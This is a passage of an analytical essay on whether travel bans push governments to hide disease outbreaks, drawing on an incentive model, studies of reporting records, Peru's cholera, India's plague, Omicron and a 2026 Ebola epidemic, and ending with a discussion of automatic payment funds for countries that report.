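Critics of travel bans predict that governments will hide outbreaks if they see other countries lose tourists for reporting theirs. On 26 November 2021 Joe Phaahla, South Africa's health minister, said that the Omicron bans sent countries with good sequencing the message that "those capabilities must be driven underground", according to Manila Bulletin's *South Africa calls travel bans 'draconian, unjustified'* (2021). In May 2026 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, gave a similar warning about Ebola restrictions, according to The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). Officials often make this claim, but whether it is true depends on what else a government stands to lose by keeping quiet.

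### A government's choice

A government that has just learned of an outbreak can report it or wait. If it reports, it suffers a loss L from other countries' restrictions and receives help worth B. If it waits, there is a probability q that someone else exposes the outbreak, and the government then suffers a loss M, which includes late restrictions and the anger of the countries it misled. Waiting also causes domestic harm D, because the disease spreads while the government does less about it. A government that cares only about these costs reports now if

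L − B < qM + D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L = 100, B = 10, q = 0.5, M = 140 and D = 15, in any unit of money. Reporting costs 90 and waiting costs 0.5 × 140 + 15 = 85, so the government waits. An extra payment of 10 for reporting would cut the cost of reporting to 80, and the government would report. It would also report if q rose to 0.6, because waiting would then cost 99. Neither change requires anyone to lift a travel ban. A heavy penalty for reporting may therefore produce silence or not, depending on the other terms.

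In the basic model in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), only the country itself can reveal its outbreak. It reports only if sanctions would cost it no more than the deaths that WHO's help would prevent. If an epidemic would cost the country 400, and help would cut the chance of one from 30% to 10%, the help is worth 20% of 400, or 80. The country then reports if sanctions would cost it 80 or less.

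Malani and Laxminarayan add an earlier decision about how hard to look for outbreaks. Finding an outbreak benefits the government only if reporting it does. With help worth 80 and sanctions of 40, each outbreak the country finds and reports brings a net gain of 40. If sanctions rise to 70, the gain falls to 10, and money spent on surveillance returns a quarter as much. The country would still report every outbreak it found, but it would spend less on looking, so other countries would hear about fewer outbreaks.

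Two of their results are less intuitive. Sanctions imposed on a country because others suspect an outbreak make it more likely to report, since it already suffers part of the harm that reporting would bring. In the example above, restrictions worth 10 on a silent country would raise the loss from waiting to 95. By this logic, Britain weakened Namibia's reason to hide a case of Omicron when it put the country on the red list before anyone had found a case there. Better tests, however, may not lead to more reporting, a result that Malani and Laxminarayan kept in the published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011). Other governments react more strongly to a report they trust, so a country with excellent laboratories can lose more by reporting an outbreak than a country whose reports are trusted less.

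The simple inequality leaves out reputation. If a government reports honestly this year, others may believe it next year when it says an outbreak is over. Chong He (2023), in *Reporting infectious diseases truthfully to reduce public psychological panic*, extended the one-off game to an endlessly repeated one and found that the country became more willing to report truthfully. The inequality also assumes that the government alone bears L and decides whether to report. In practice, hotels and exporters bear most of L, and the doctors and virologists who find the outbreak may think they have a professional duty to announce it and can often publish without asking a minister.

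### What Peru and India lost

*Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) gives the figures that people usually quote for L, which come from two outbreaks in the 1990s.

In January 1991 health officials found cholera on the Peruvian coast north of Lima. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 people, and 66 had died. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru, and Argentina banned its fish and called off a football match. Within two weeks the European Community had stopped buying Peruvian fish, and it later banned all imports from the country. That April WHO and the American health agency CDC pointed out that nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by imported food. Peru lost more than $770 million in trade that year and an estimated $150 million in tourism. Malani and Laxminarayan put the combined loss from food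 sales and tourism at $790 million, so the total is uncertain, but they say it far exceeded what the epidemic cost Peru in health and lost work.

In September 1994 a hospital in Surat, India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Officials announced plague at once instead of waiting a week for laboratory results. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. WHO asked other governments not to restrict trade or travel, but countries across Asia and the eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, several Gulf states stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. India lost at least 2.2 million tourists, and most estimates put the total loss above $2 billion. WHO's investigators found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, but an Indian institute later reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague. Peru and Vietnam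 both confirmed more plague than India in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted trade or travel with them because of it.

Cash and Narasimhan expected these losses to make other countries more reluctant to report. But India and Peru would not have saved all of this money by keeping quiet. Television crews were filming people in masks leaving Surat, and cholera soon reached Ecuador, Colombia and Chile, so neither government could have hidden its outbreak for long. Some tourists would also have avoided India even with open borders. The figures are good evidence that the restrictions were out of proportion to the risk, but they are less useful as evidence about the incentive to hide, which depends on how L compares with the cost of waiting.

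India's experience also offers some support for confirming an outbreak before announcing it. A week's delay might have spared the country much of the panic, but it would have been a terrible gamble, since officials could not know on 20 September that the disease would not spread through Surat.

### What reporting records show

The ideal study would compare countries that had just seen a neighbour punished for reporting an outbreak with similar countries that had not. Researchers have had to rely on less direct comparisons.

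*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) analysed how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, to see whether they reported slowly because they couldn't detect disease or because they were unwilling to disclose it. It found evidence that unwillingness contributes to delay, so better laboratories alone may not be enough to make reporting prompt. This is the most direct support for the critics, although it concerns late reports and not outbreaks that governments never disclosed.

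Inability to detect and confirm outbreaks explains much of the delay in reporting them. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* covers 16 outbreaks with usable dates, in which a median of 29 days passed between the first case and detection. Countries could not have been concealing outbreaks during that time, because nobody knew about them yet. The median time from detection was 23 days to confirmation and 30 days to declaration, so confirmation also took up most of the delay after detection. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff and tests, along with political and bureaucratic obstacles.

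Other researchers have looked at q, the chance of being found out. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* states its main result in its title. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compares the dates of official WHO reports with those of ProMED-mail, an email network that circulates news of outbreaks, and links the size of the gap to civil liberties. Both results fit the model, since journalists make a hidden outbreak more likely to be discovered. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have better laboratories, and the second study also linked the gap to human development.

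*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) has a better test because it uses a change in the rules. Before the International Health Regulations were reformed, WHO could not publish news of an outbreak unless the country confirmed it. The reform removed that condition, which raised q for every country. Ge argues that this should have made little difference to close partners of the United States and its allies, which could already expect help and few restrictions, and more difference to other countries, which could expect mostly restrictions. Ge measured political distance by how differently a country and the United States voted at the UN General Assembly. The outcome was the number of notices WHO published about each of 151 countries in its Disease Outbreak News between 1996 and 2019.

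After the reform, countries further from the United States did report more. Across eight versions of the analysis, each extra point of distance was associated with a 5% to 43% rise in the yearly number of reports plus one, which means 0.1 to 0.9 more reports for a country with one report a year. The smallest estimate is not statistically significant, and the large ones come from versions that allow each country its own time trend. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference.

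WHO may have started publishing more on its own, so Ge removed the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. It also held after Ge controlled for outbreaks recorded in a separate medical database, which makes it less likely that the isolated countries just had more disease. Ge dates the change to 2005, although the new Regulations took effect in 2007, arguing that WHO's conduct during SARS had already shown governments what to expect. That choice is reasonable, but it weakens the analysis by making it harder to separate the effects of the reform from everything else that SARS changed.

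Meningitis is the only case here with evidence on both a penalty and a reward for reporting. In 1987 the disease spread at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55. Officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where meningitis was common, which gave governments a reason not to report cases. In 1996, after a large epidemic, WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) follows 54 African countries through both changes and uses measles, which neither policy affected, as a comparison.

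| Change in the yearly trend of countries reporting any cases | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hajj vaccine rule | −5.0 points | −1.6 points (not significant) | −3.4 points (borderline) |
| After vaccine supply for reported outbreaks | +6.2 points | −0.4 points (not significant) | +6.6 points |

The fall in reporting after 1988 came mostly from countries outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues think this is because a country with few past cases could credibly claim to have none, whereas nobody would have believed that claim from a country inside the belt. But the fall may simply reflect the end of an epidemic. Reporting peaked in the epidemic year of 1987, and when an epidemic passes, countries with only a handful of cases are the first to reach zero. The comparison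 with measles can't rule this out, because measles has its own epidemics.

The rise after 1996 is harder to explain away, because supplying vaccine should have reduced outbreaks. WHO also standardised its reporting methods then, but Laxminarayan and colleagues expected this to matter most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it. They still caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect.

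The evidence that governments respond to incentives is therefore fairly good, though it is stronger for help and exposure than for penalties. The only penalty in the meningitis study was a vaccination rule, which is much milder than a travel ban, and its effect is less certain than that of offering vaccine. Critics who want more reporting have stronger evidence for offering vaccine to countries that report than for abolishing travel bans.

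### Outbreaks that leave no record

None of these studies can count outbreaks that governments hid successfully, because those outbreaks do not appear in anyone's data. WHO's published notices, which several of the studies use, are especially selective. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* explains that WHO generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of the national authorities to verify an outbreak. An outbreak that a government denied until it ended would probably be missing altogether, so the average delay among known outbreaks could look short even if many governments hid others.

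The number of known cases is a poor guide to how often governments hide outbreaks, because nobody knows what share of hidden outbreaks outsiders expose. Ten known cases would mean 20 in all if outsiders expose half of them, but 100 if they expose a tenth. The number of known cases can even rise while concealment falls. Suppose better monitoring raises the share exposed from a tenth to half, and governments respond by hiding 40 outbreaks where they once hid 100. Known cases would double from 10 to 20, although concealment had fallen by more than half.

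SARS is the best-known case of a government hiding an outbreak. China reported about 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002. According to Ge, WHO's internet monitoring had detected signs of an influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November, but the government dismissed WHO's request for information. An infected doctor then travelled to Hong Kong, and the disease spread to about 30 countries. Had it died out in Guangdong, few people outside China would have heard of it. SARS doesn't establish the critics' claim that penalties make countries hide outbreaks, because a government may hide an epidemic to avoid embarrassment at home as well as restrictions abroad.

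*Epidemiology of Cholera in the Philippines* states that fear of trade and travel sanctions still deters accurate reporting of cholera there and elsewhere in Asia, though it does not measure how much goes unreported. According to *Influences of community engagement and health system strengthening for cholera control*, people also associate cholera with bad water and a lack of modernity, so a government may not want to be known as the source of an outbreak. That deterrent would remain even without trade and travel sanctions.

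Genomes and blood samples can sometimes reveal an outbreak years later, but they can't easily show whether a government hid it deliberately. The earliest known South African sample of Omicron was collected sixteen days before the country reported the variant, but nobody thinks South Africa hid it. If a government had withheld a finding for ten of those days, the genomic evidence could look much the same.

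### South Africa's decision to report

South Africa reported Omicron despite the bans that had followed its discovery of Beta (Fortune, 2022), but it had little chance of keeping the variant secret. According to WNYC Studios' *Crediting the Researchers Who Told Us About Omicron*, a researcher in Hong Kong had uploaded genomes on 22 November, a day before even the Botswana laboratory did. With the other numbers from the worked example, the model predicts that a government will report whenever q is above about 0.54. Here q was close to 1, so the model predicts that South Africa would report despite the penalty. Its decision is therefore weak evidence about whether penalties would deter a country where one laboratory, under a minister's control, has the only samples.

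Some South Africans thought the country should have waited before announcing the variant. Geordin Hill-Lewis, the mayor of Cape Town, said that if the world was going to punish South Africa for finding variants, the country should "know what we're dealing with" before announcing one. He accepted that the government should not withhold information, but wanted it to speak to the countries that send tourists before going public (News24's *Covid-19* (2021)). Marc Wachsberger, who runs a hotel group, wanted scientists to check first whether vaccines worked against the variant, and expected an answer within a week or two (SowetanLIVE's *Hotelier accuses scientists of ‘fearmongering’ over new Covid-19 variant* (2021)). Sampson and Parsons (2021), in *Omicron*, asked whether the scientists' wish for "bragging rights" had overcome their judgement.

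None of them proposed hiding the variant for good, but during a two-week delay infections could grow about 25-fold before anyone abroad began to prepare. Keith Cloete, the head of the Western Cape's health department, told the mayor that to be credible, officials should be honest about what they know at any given time, including what they are unsure of. African Arguments' *Rich countries can’t feign shock if the next variant goes undetected* called the idea of waiting unethical, but said it was understandable and widely shared across the country.

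These remarks show that the bans made disclosure less popular, at least among people who lost money by it, but not that anyone disclosed less. The most serious threat came in April 2022 from Tulio de Oliveira, whose team had announced Omicron. He said he would stop sharing his data internationally if bans followed another discovery, but would continue to give it to the South African government (TimesLIVE's *Virologist issues warning to world over Covid-19 travel bans on SA* (2022)). He said this in an interview about two new Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, which his laboratory had just made public. His threat may have been a bargaining tactic. If he had carried it out, the government would still have had a duty to notify WHO, but foreign scientists would have lost the genomes they need to test vaccines and check the government's account.

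### Unjust penalties and penalties that deter

Critics often say both that penalties for reporting are unfair and that they cause concealment. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, was complaining about fairness when it likened the bans to a punishment for good sequencing. Phaahla was making a prediction when he warned about driving laboratories underground. The complaint about fairness can be right even if the prediction is wrong. South Africa would have given the warning regardless of the bans, but that doesn't make southern Africa's losses any fairer.

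A penalty can also deter reporting without being unjust. If a flight ban delayed the spread of a deadly virus by a month, other governments might be right to impose it, even though the next country to find such a virus would have a stronger reason not to report it. Those governments would have to weigh the lives saved now against the warnings they might lose later.

Measures that improve reporting can make the unfairness worse. In Ge's model, isolated countries start reporting once WHO has the power to publish, because they then expect restrictions whether or not they report. Before the reform, they kept quiet and had neither restrictions nor help. Afterwards, they face strong restrictions and receive little help, while other countries benefit from the warning.

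An unexpected payment after an outbreak can make up for an unfair loss, but it can't affect the government's earlier decision about whether to report. Compensation can influence that decision only if the government already expects it when its laboratory raises the alarm. At that point, the government may have only a few odd test results and no idea how large its losses will be.

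## Rules and payments meant to protect countries that report

A government that reports an outbreak has some legal protection against other countries closing their borders, but almost no financial protection if they do. Governments revised the International Health Regulations, which provide the legal protection, in 2024, partly because of what happened during COVID-19. Two years later, an Ebola epidemic in central Africa became the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the revised Regulations.

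### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments, which WHO's members adopted in June 2024, took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a PHEIC that threatens to overwhelm health systems in many countries. They also set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and laboratories. The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty.

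The amendments changed little about border measures. A country hurt by a travel ban could already request consultations with the government that imposed it. It can now also make the request through WHO's Director-General, who may help the two sides reach a solution. Because the talks are usually confidential, outsiders may never learn whether anyone uses this route. The conditions Article 43 sets for these measures stayed the same, and WHO gained no power to enforce them. A new committee of governments oversees how countries apply the Regulations, but it can only advise and assist.

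The most important country outside the amended rules is the United States, which rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. The rejection made little difference to the travel bans that followed, because the old Article 43 sets the same conditions. Leaving WHO probably mattered more, because the United States had been its largest contributor. Khabook reports on Völkerrechtsblog that WHO then cut programmes for lack of money, including some in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

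### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The first known patient was a health worker from Mongbwalu, in the north-eastern Congolese province of Ituri, who fell ill around 24 April and died in Bunia, the provincial capital. But the epidemic had begun earlier. The Congolese Red Cross later reported that a series of deaths had been frightening people around Mongbwalu since 30 March, and in August WHO's regional director for Africa said that genome sequencing pointed to a start as early as February. These dates come from allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), a Deutsche Welle reconstruction that, despite its title, is about the Democratic Republic of Congo.

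WHO learned on 5 May of an unknown illness that was killing many people in Mongbwalu. On 15 May the Congolese government declared an Ebola outbreak, after the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the rare Bundibugyo species. By 16 May, Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Uganda had also confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, both in travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other. The Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, but not a pandemic emergency.

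The American and Canadian measures against Congo, Uganda and South Sudan followed within days. On 22 May WHO issued temporary recommendations (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026) that advised all governments not to suspend flights from the affected countries or refuse entry to travellers from them. Instead, WHO asked Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers with a questionnaire and a temperature check. Only those two countries had documented cases on that date, so South Sudan was under restrictions without a published case, much as Namibia had been in 2021.

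North American and African governments imposed more restrictions anyway, ranging from stricter screening to quarantine and entry bans, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*. WHO's advice has hardly changed since. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that in November WHO again recommended targeted measures for travellers who may have been exposed.

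By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones. Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, calls the outbreak the fastest-growing and second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

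### Why the alarm came late

Forty-six days passed between 30 March and the declaration on 15 May. There is much better evidence for other explanations of this gap than for a government hiding the outbreak to avoid penalties.

One is that the local test, GeneXpert, cannot detect the Bundibugyo species of Ebola that caused this outbreak, though Congo's Ebola surveillance relies mainly on it. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of the national laboratory, told Michigan Public that the first samples tested negative for Ebola on a GeneXpert machine on 30 April, as did more samples a couple of weeks later. Officials eventually sent samples to Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away. According to Truthdig's *In Congo, a Newly Complex Ebola Emergency*, there were 13 samples, and a supply problem had interfered with their refrigeration.

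In July the co-chairs of the High Level Independent Panel on pandemic financing wrote in *HLIP Co-Chair Priorities for Urgent Action to Accelerate Financing for Ebola* (2026) that the lack of a suitable test near patients was a critical gap that delayed reporting. They are right, but the missing test explains only the end of the delay. If the first samples reached a machine on 30 April, a perfect test would have brought the declaration forward by about two weeks. It would not have helped during the month before, when people were dying and nobody was testing them for Ebola.

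Doctors and nurses may not have suspected Ebola because malaria and typhoid are common in the region, according to Insurance Journal's *Ebola’s Silent Spread in Congo Exposes Surveillance Gaps* (2026). Malaria is a sensible first guess for a single feverish patient, but a much worse explanation for a series of deaths, some with bleeding, in a place with a history of Ebola. Africa CDC criticised local health workers for their "critically low initial index of clinical suspicion", noting that even a colleague's death had not led to a quicker diagnosis.

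Residents had noticed a pattern of unusual deaths. Dieudonne Lossa Dekhana, who coordinates civil society groups in Ituri, told Deutsche Welle that several people had died after high fevers, often with traces of blood around the mouth or other body openings. The Red Cross linked the deaths to a funeral at which mourners replaced one coffin with another. According to Truthdig, some families blamed mystical forces. They were wrong about the cause, but a health official could still have believed their reports of unusual deaths and tested for what was killing people.

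Showing that this was testimonial injustice would require finding out whom the residents told, and whether that person doubted them, had no means of investigating, or never received the message. Any disbelief would also have been between Congolese villagers and Congolese officials, so the usual complaint that rich countries distrust poor ones wouldn't apply, although prejudice about class or education could have the same effect.

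Cuts in foreign aid may explain why the message had no effect. Khabook reports that the United States cancelled about 80% of global health awards from USAID, its development agency, and that thousands of community health workers lost their jobs as a result. Such workers are the most likely to report unexplained deaths. In Mongabay's *People kept dying* (2026), a doctor from the International Rescue Committee also blames the cuts for weakening surveillance. ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, contrasts 2026 with a Bundibugyo outbreak in Congo in 2012, when aid-funded surveillance was in place.

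This explanation fits the month that the faulty test cannot account for. But the comparison with 2012 is weak, because the two outbreaks were also in different places, and armed groups and mobile gold miners made this one harder to track. A record showing that Mongbwalu itself had lost its health workers by March would be better evidence. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) rightly uses "may" in its title.

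Neither Deutsche Welle's reconstruction nor the financing panel mentions fear of travel bans. The dates are also evidence against concealment, since the government announced the outbreak on the day the Kinshasa results confirmed it, and WHO had heard about the unknown illness ten days earlier. There is no evidence that any official in Ituri kept quiet in April to protect local trade, though one might have. The epidemic is a good argument for better tests and more health workers, but it is weak evidence that travel bans cause concealment.

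### Penalties that outlasted the outbreak

Uganda did most of what the Regulations require. It confirmed its first two cases within 24 hours of each other and reported them immediately. It also postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw two million people, according to allAfrica's *Uganda*. In July Africa CDC said that all 836 contacts had completed their monitoring and asked the United States to remove Uganda from its entry ban (Xinhua, *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda*, 2026).

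The health ministry declared the outbreak over on 28 July. WHO did so on 26 August, after its standard 42 days without a new case. Diana Atwine, the ministry's top civil servant, said that the restrictions were still hurting the economy and that the countries that imposed them had been waiting for the 42 days to pass, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The 42-day standard was a fair reason to keep restrictions until late August, but several governments kept them longer.

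The United Arab Emirates eased its measures on 26 September, a month after WHO's announcement (Etukuri, *UAE eases Ebola-related entry measures for Uganda*, 2026). The American ban was still in force on 12 October (Daily Monitor, *Ebola*, 2026). Qatar did not lift its restrictions until late November. Africa CDC credits Uganda's foreign ministry for its sustained talks with the Qatari authorities (allAfrica, *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions*, 2026).

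A government could defend the delay by saying that the epidemic in neighboring Congo was still growing and that Uganda might import another case. But a travel ban justified that way could last as long as Congo's epidemic. In that case, Uganda would not get the ban lifted any sooner by containing its own outbreak.

Kenya had a similar experience after it confirmed an imported case on 6 October and traced eight further cases to it. Two of the nine patients died, and there were no new cases after 19 October. Saudi Arabia still imposed travel restrictions. On 3 November, in allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), Africa CDC called for their removal and said African countries must not face disproportionate restrictions "simply because they are African". It pointed out that France had also recently detected an imported case.

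The comparison with France is the right kind of test, but it needs more detail. If France's patient infected nobody, a government could treat Kenya differently without being prejudiced, at least until Kenya had gone some weeks without a case. Restricting Kenya but not a European country with a similar cluster would be much harder to justify.

One American plan more directly suggests doubt about Kenyan competence. According to Khabook, the United States negotiated a quarantine facility on a Kenyan military base that would admit only Americans and have no Kenyan public health staff. Kenya's High Court suspended the plan. The Americans may have wanted only to control their own citizens' care. But if they thought Kenyan health officials had nothing to contribute, the containment of the October cluster is evidence that they were wrong.

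These disputes do not divide neatly into a rich North and a poor South. In late May Uganda closed its border with Congo, although WHO had discouraged this (PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo*). Uganda was itself suffering from border restrictions at the time. Some of the longest came from Gulf states, which few people would call former colonial powers. As with Omicron, prejudice alone can't explain the pattern of restrictions.

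### The case for restrictions

Governments had better reasons to close their borders to Ebola than to Omicron. There is no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus, and about half of the confirmed patients have died. In mid-May nobody knew how big the epidemic was, and two unconnected cases in Kampala within a day suggested that Congo had many more cases than it had counted. Airport screening also misses infected people who don't yet feel ill. WHO asks health workers to monitor contacts for 21 days, so a traveller could pass a temperature check and fall ill two weeks later.

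Another argument for travel bans, which Khabook does not consider, is that they can prevent Ebola cases. He cites studies of past outbreaks which found that travel restrictions delay the spread of a disease but do not prevent it. That was a strong objection to bans during Omicron, because each country was going to have a large wave anyway. But a country with good hospitals can usually stop an Ebola outbreak after a handful of cases. Suppose a country would otherwise receive two infected travellers, and each would start a cluster of nine cases like Kenya's. A ban that stops one of them prevents nine cases rather than delaying them.

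The main reply is that a country can get most of this benefit without a ban. People with Ebola generally do not infect others before they have symptoms, so a health service can prevent most onward infections by contacting every arriving traveller daily for three weeks and isolating anyone who falls ill. Where such monitoring is practical, a ban is hard to defend under Article 43. The United States could afford to monitor the small number of travellers from Congo and Uganda.

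A ban may also target the wrong people. Khabook describes the American ban as based on nationality. Such a ban would exclude a Congolese citizen who had spent the year in Brussels and admit an American returning from Bunia, although only the American could have met an Ebola patient in Ituri.

Uganda has a stronger case for closing its border, because people cross its land border with Congo every day and it can't follow them all up by phone for three weeks. But the objection to closures is also strongest there. WHO warned on 17 May that closures push people towards informal crossings that nobody monitors, in advice circulated by its regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2026). An infected trader who would have gone through a screening post might cross through the bush instead. Whether Uganda's closure reduced the risk depends on how many people it kept at home and how many it diverted to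 informal crossings.

The same advice claims that border closures "have no basis in science", which goes too far. Closing a border can reduce the number of infected people who cross it. The scientific questions are how large the reduction is and whether screening and monitoring would do nearly as well at less cost.

### Why Article 43 restrains so little

The absence of sanctions is only part of the problem. Many international rules lack sanctions, and governments follow them because they expect to need their protection one day. This motive is weak here because the United States is unlikely to be the next country to report Ebola, and if it were, few governments would dare to ban its travellers for long.

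Domestic politics also favours bans. Voters will blame the minister who let flights continue if an infected traveller arrives, while most of the people hurt by an unnecessary ban live abroad and cannot vote. Canada explicitly linked its suspension of immigration documents to the football World Cup, which it was about to co-host. A case at a stadium would have done the government serious political damage, even if doctors had isolated the patient before anyone else caught the virus.

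Early uncertainty also gives governments a legal excuse for their measures. That excuse was reasonable on 18 May but was no longer reasonable for Uganda by September. The compulsory three-month review does little to make a government notice such a change, because the government reviews its own measure and can decide to keep it.

Affected countries are also in a weak position to complain when they need help from the country restricting their citizens, and they will probably do so politely. Africa CDC's statement to Saudi Arabia called the kingdom a long-standing friend, asked it to lift its restrictions on Kenya, and appealed to it for money. By then donors had paid out only about a third of what they had pledged for the epidemic.

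### Automatic payments for reporting

If rules can't prevent the losses, someone could pay for them. The High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) recommended a financial mechanism to offset the economic harm that comes from reporting an epidemic quickly, but gave it only a sentence. In October 2026 a group of ten public health and finance specialists, among them Robert Agyarko and Roojin Habibi, set out a fuller proposal in Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*

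Agyarko and colleagues want governments, development banks and regional organisations to create a fund or insurance scheme that pays countries soon after they report a dangerous outbreak. The payment would be automatic once the WHO Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern or a pandemic emergency. Its size would not depend on the country's actual losses, which take months to calculate. Poorer countries would receive more, and high-income countries would receive nothing. Agyarko and colleagues compare this to schemes that compensate farmers for livestock lost to disease, where a private loss also brings a public benefit.

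The proposal has two advantages. A finance minister would know before an outbreak roughly how much money a declaration would bring, so the payment could affect the decision to report. The money would also be new. The $3.9 million in emergency funds that WHO released in the first days of the Ebola response was for fighting the disease and could not replace lost tourism. But a fund that paid only a few million dollars would change few decisions when a country faced losses like Peru's in 1991.

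Funders have tried automatic payments before, but to pay for outbreak response rather than to reward reporting. Under the World Bank's pandemic bonds, a scheme that has since ended, investors' money went to affected countries if an outbreak passed certain thresholds. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, launched a small outbreak insurance product in Senegal in 2022, according to PreventionWeb's *Scalable solutions in pandemic and epidemic risk finance*.

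Every such scheme involves a trade-off between speed and certainty. Investors like payment thresholds such as a minimum number of deaths, because a government can't easily manipulate them to obtain a payment. But an outbreak reaches them only after many people have died. A PHEIC declaration can come much earlier. In May 2026, the declaration came two days after Congo announced the outbreak, which suggests that a fund using this trigger could have paid quickly.

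Agyarko and colleagues say their mechanism could have rewarded Congo and Uganda for identifying the outbreak and reporting it quickly. This is a fair claim about Uganda. Congo reported quickly once it knew what the disease was, but by then the virus had probably been spreading for almost three months. GeneXpert did not detect Bundibugyo, and a promised payment would not have changed that. The payment might have helped indirectly by giving the government a reason to spend more on surveillance in earlier years, but buying suitable tests would have been a more dependable way to detect the outbreak sooner.

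### What the trigger would miss

WHO has declared only nine PHEICs since the 2005 Regulations took effect in 2007, while countries report many smaller outbreaks every year. A fund that paid only the countries where a new PHEIC began would leave out several of the countries that have suffered most from travel bans.

| Country | Restrictions abroad | New PHEIC? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2021 | Omicron travel bans | No, COVID-19 had been one since January 2020 | None |
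| DR Congo, 2026 | Entry bans, closed border | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2026 | Entry bans, some for months | Yes | Yes |
| South Sudan, 2026 | American and Canadian measures | No documented case on 22 May | None |
| Kenya, 2026 | Saudi restrictions | No, it joined an existing one | None |

The first row is awkward for the proposal because Agyarko and colleagues use Omicron as their main example of the harm they want to repair. They could extend the payments to dangerous new variants and to imported cases during an existing emergency, but then someone would have to decide which variants count, and the trigger would be less simple.

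A fund triggered by a PHEIC declaration would also probably pay nothing to a country that finds an outbreak early, reports it and stops it within a fortnight, even if its neighbours have cancelled flights in the meantime. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports the view that an emergency declaration shows that earlier efforts have failed. If so, the fund would pay only after failures, although it is supposed to encourage successes.

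Moral hazard is the risk that people take less care once someone else covers their losses. Its crudest form, in which a government lets Ebola spread to collect a grant, is not a serious worry here because the epidemic would cost far more than the grant. A bigger problem is that a payment triggered only by the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) goes to countries that report slowly as well as those that report promptly.

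In the earlier worked example, reporting an outbreak cost a government 90 and waiting cost it 85. Suppose a fund now pays the government 50 if the outbreak is declared a PHEIC. An outbreak that the government reports promptly has a 20% chance of being declared one, so the expected payment is 0.2 × 50 = 10, which lowers the cost of reporting to 80. If the government waits, there is a 50% chance that someone else exposes the outbreak. By then it would be larger and have a 60% chance of being declared a PHEIC, so the expected payment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 50 = 15, which lowers the cost of waiting to 70. Waiting was cheaper by 5 without the fund and is cheaper by 80 − 70 = 10 with it.

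The payment encourages reporting only if a PHEIC is more likely when the government reports promptly than when it waits. The chance of a PHEIC after waiting is the chance of exposure multiplied by the chance of a PHEIC after late exposure. A fund can avoid the problem by paying only governments that notified WHO promptly. In the example, waiting would then cost 85 again and reporting would cost 80, so the government would report.

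Congo's case shows how hard it is to then define "promptly". If reporting time is measured from when a laboratory confirms the disease, Congo qualifies easily, but another government could gain time by leaving samples untested. If it is measured from the first unexplained deaths, Congo fails because it had the wrong tests and too few people looking. The countries least able to detect an outbreak would then be the least likely to be paid.

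The payment would also put pressure on the Director-General, who has to consult the affected government before declaring a PHEIC. That government would have more reason to want a declaration, and whoever finances the fund would have a reason to hope against one. WHO's advisers are supposed to consider only the danger to health, which would be harder if a large payment depended on their advice.

A fund could instead pay countries when other governments impose restrictions on them that WHO has advised against. This would cover Kenya, South Sudan and the southern African countries on Britain's red list, including those without a published case, but not a country whose trade and travel continued as normal. Governments already have to report such measures to WHO, so the fund could start from those reports, though not all governments comply. It would need a rule to stop two friendly neighbours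 from closing their borders to each other to collect the money. It would also need large reserves, because governments tend to impose restrictions all at once, as they did after South Africa's report in 2021.

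## Sharing samples and data without sharing the results

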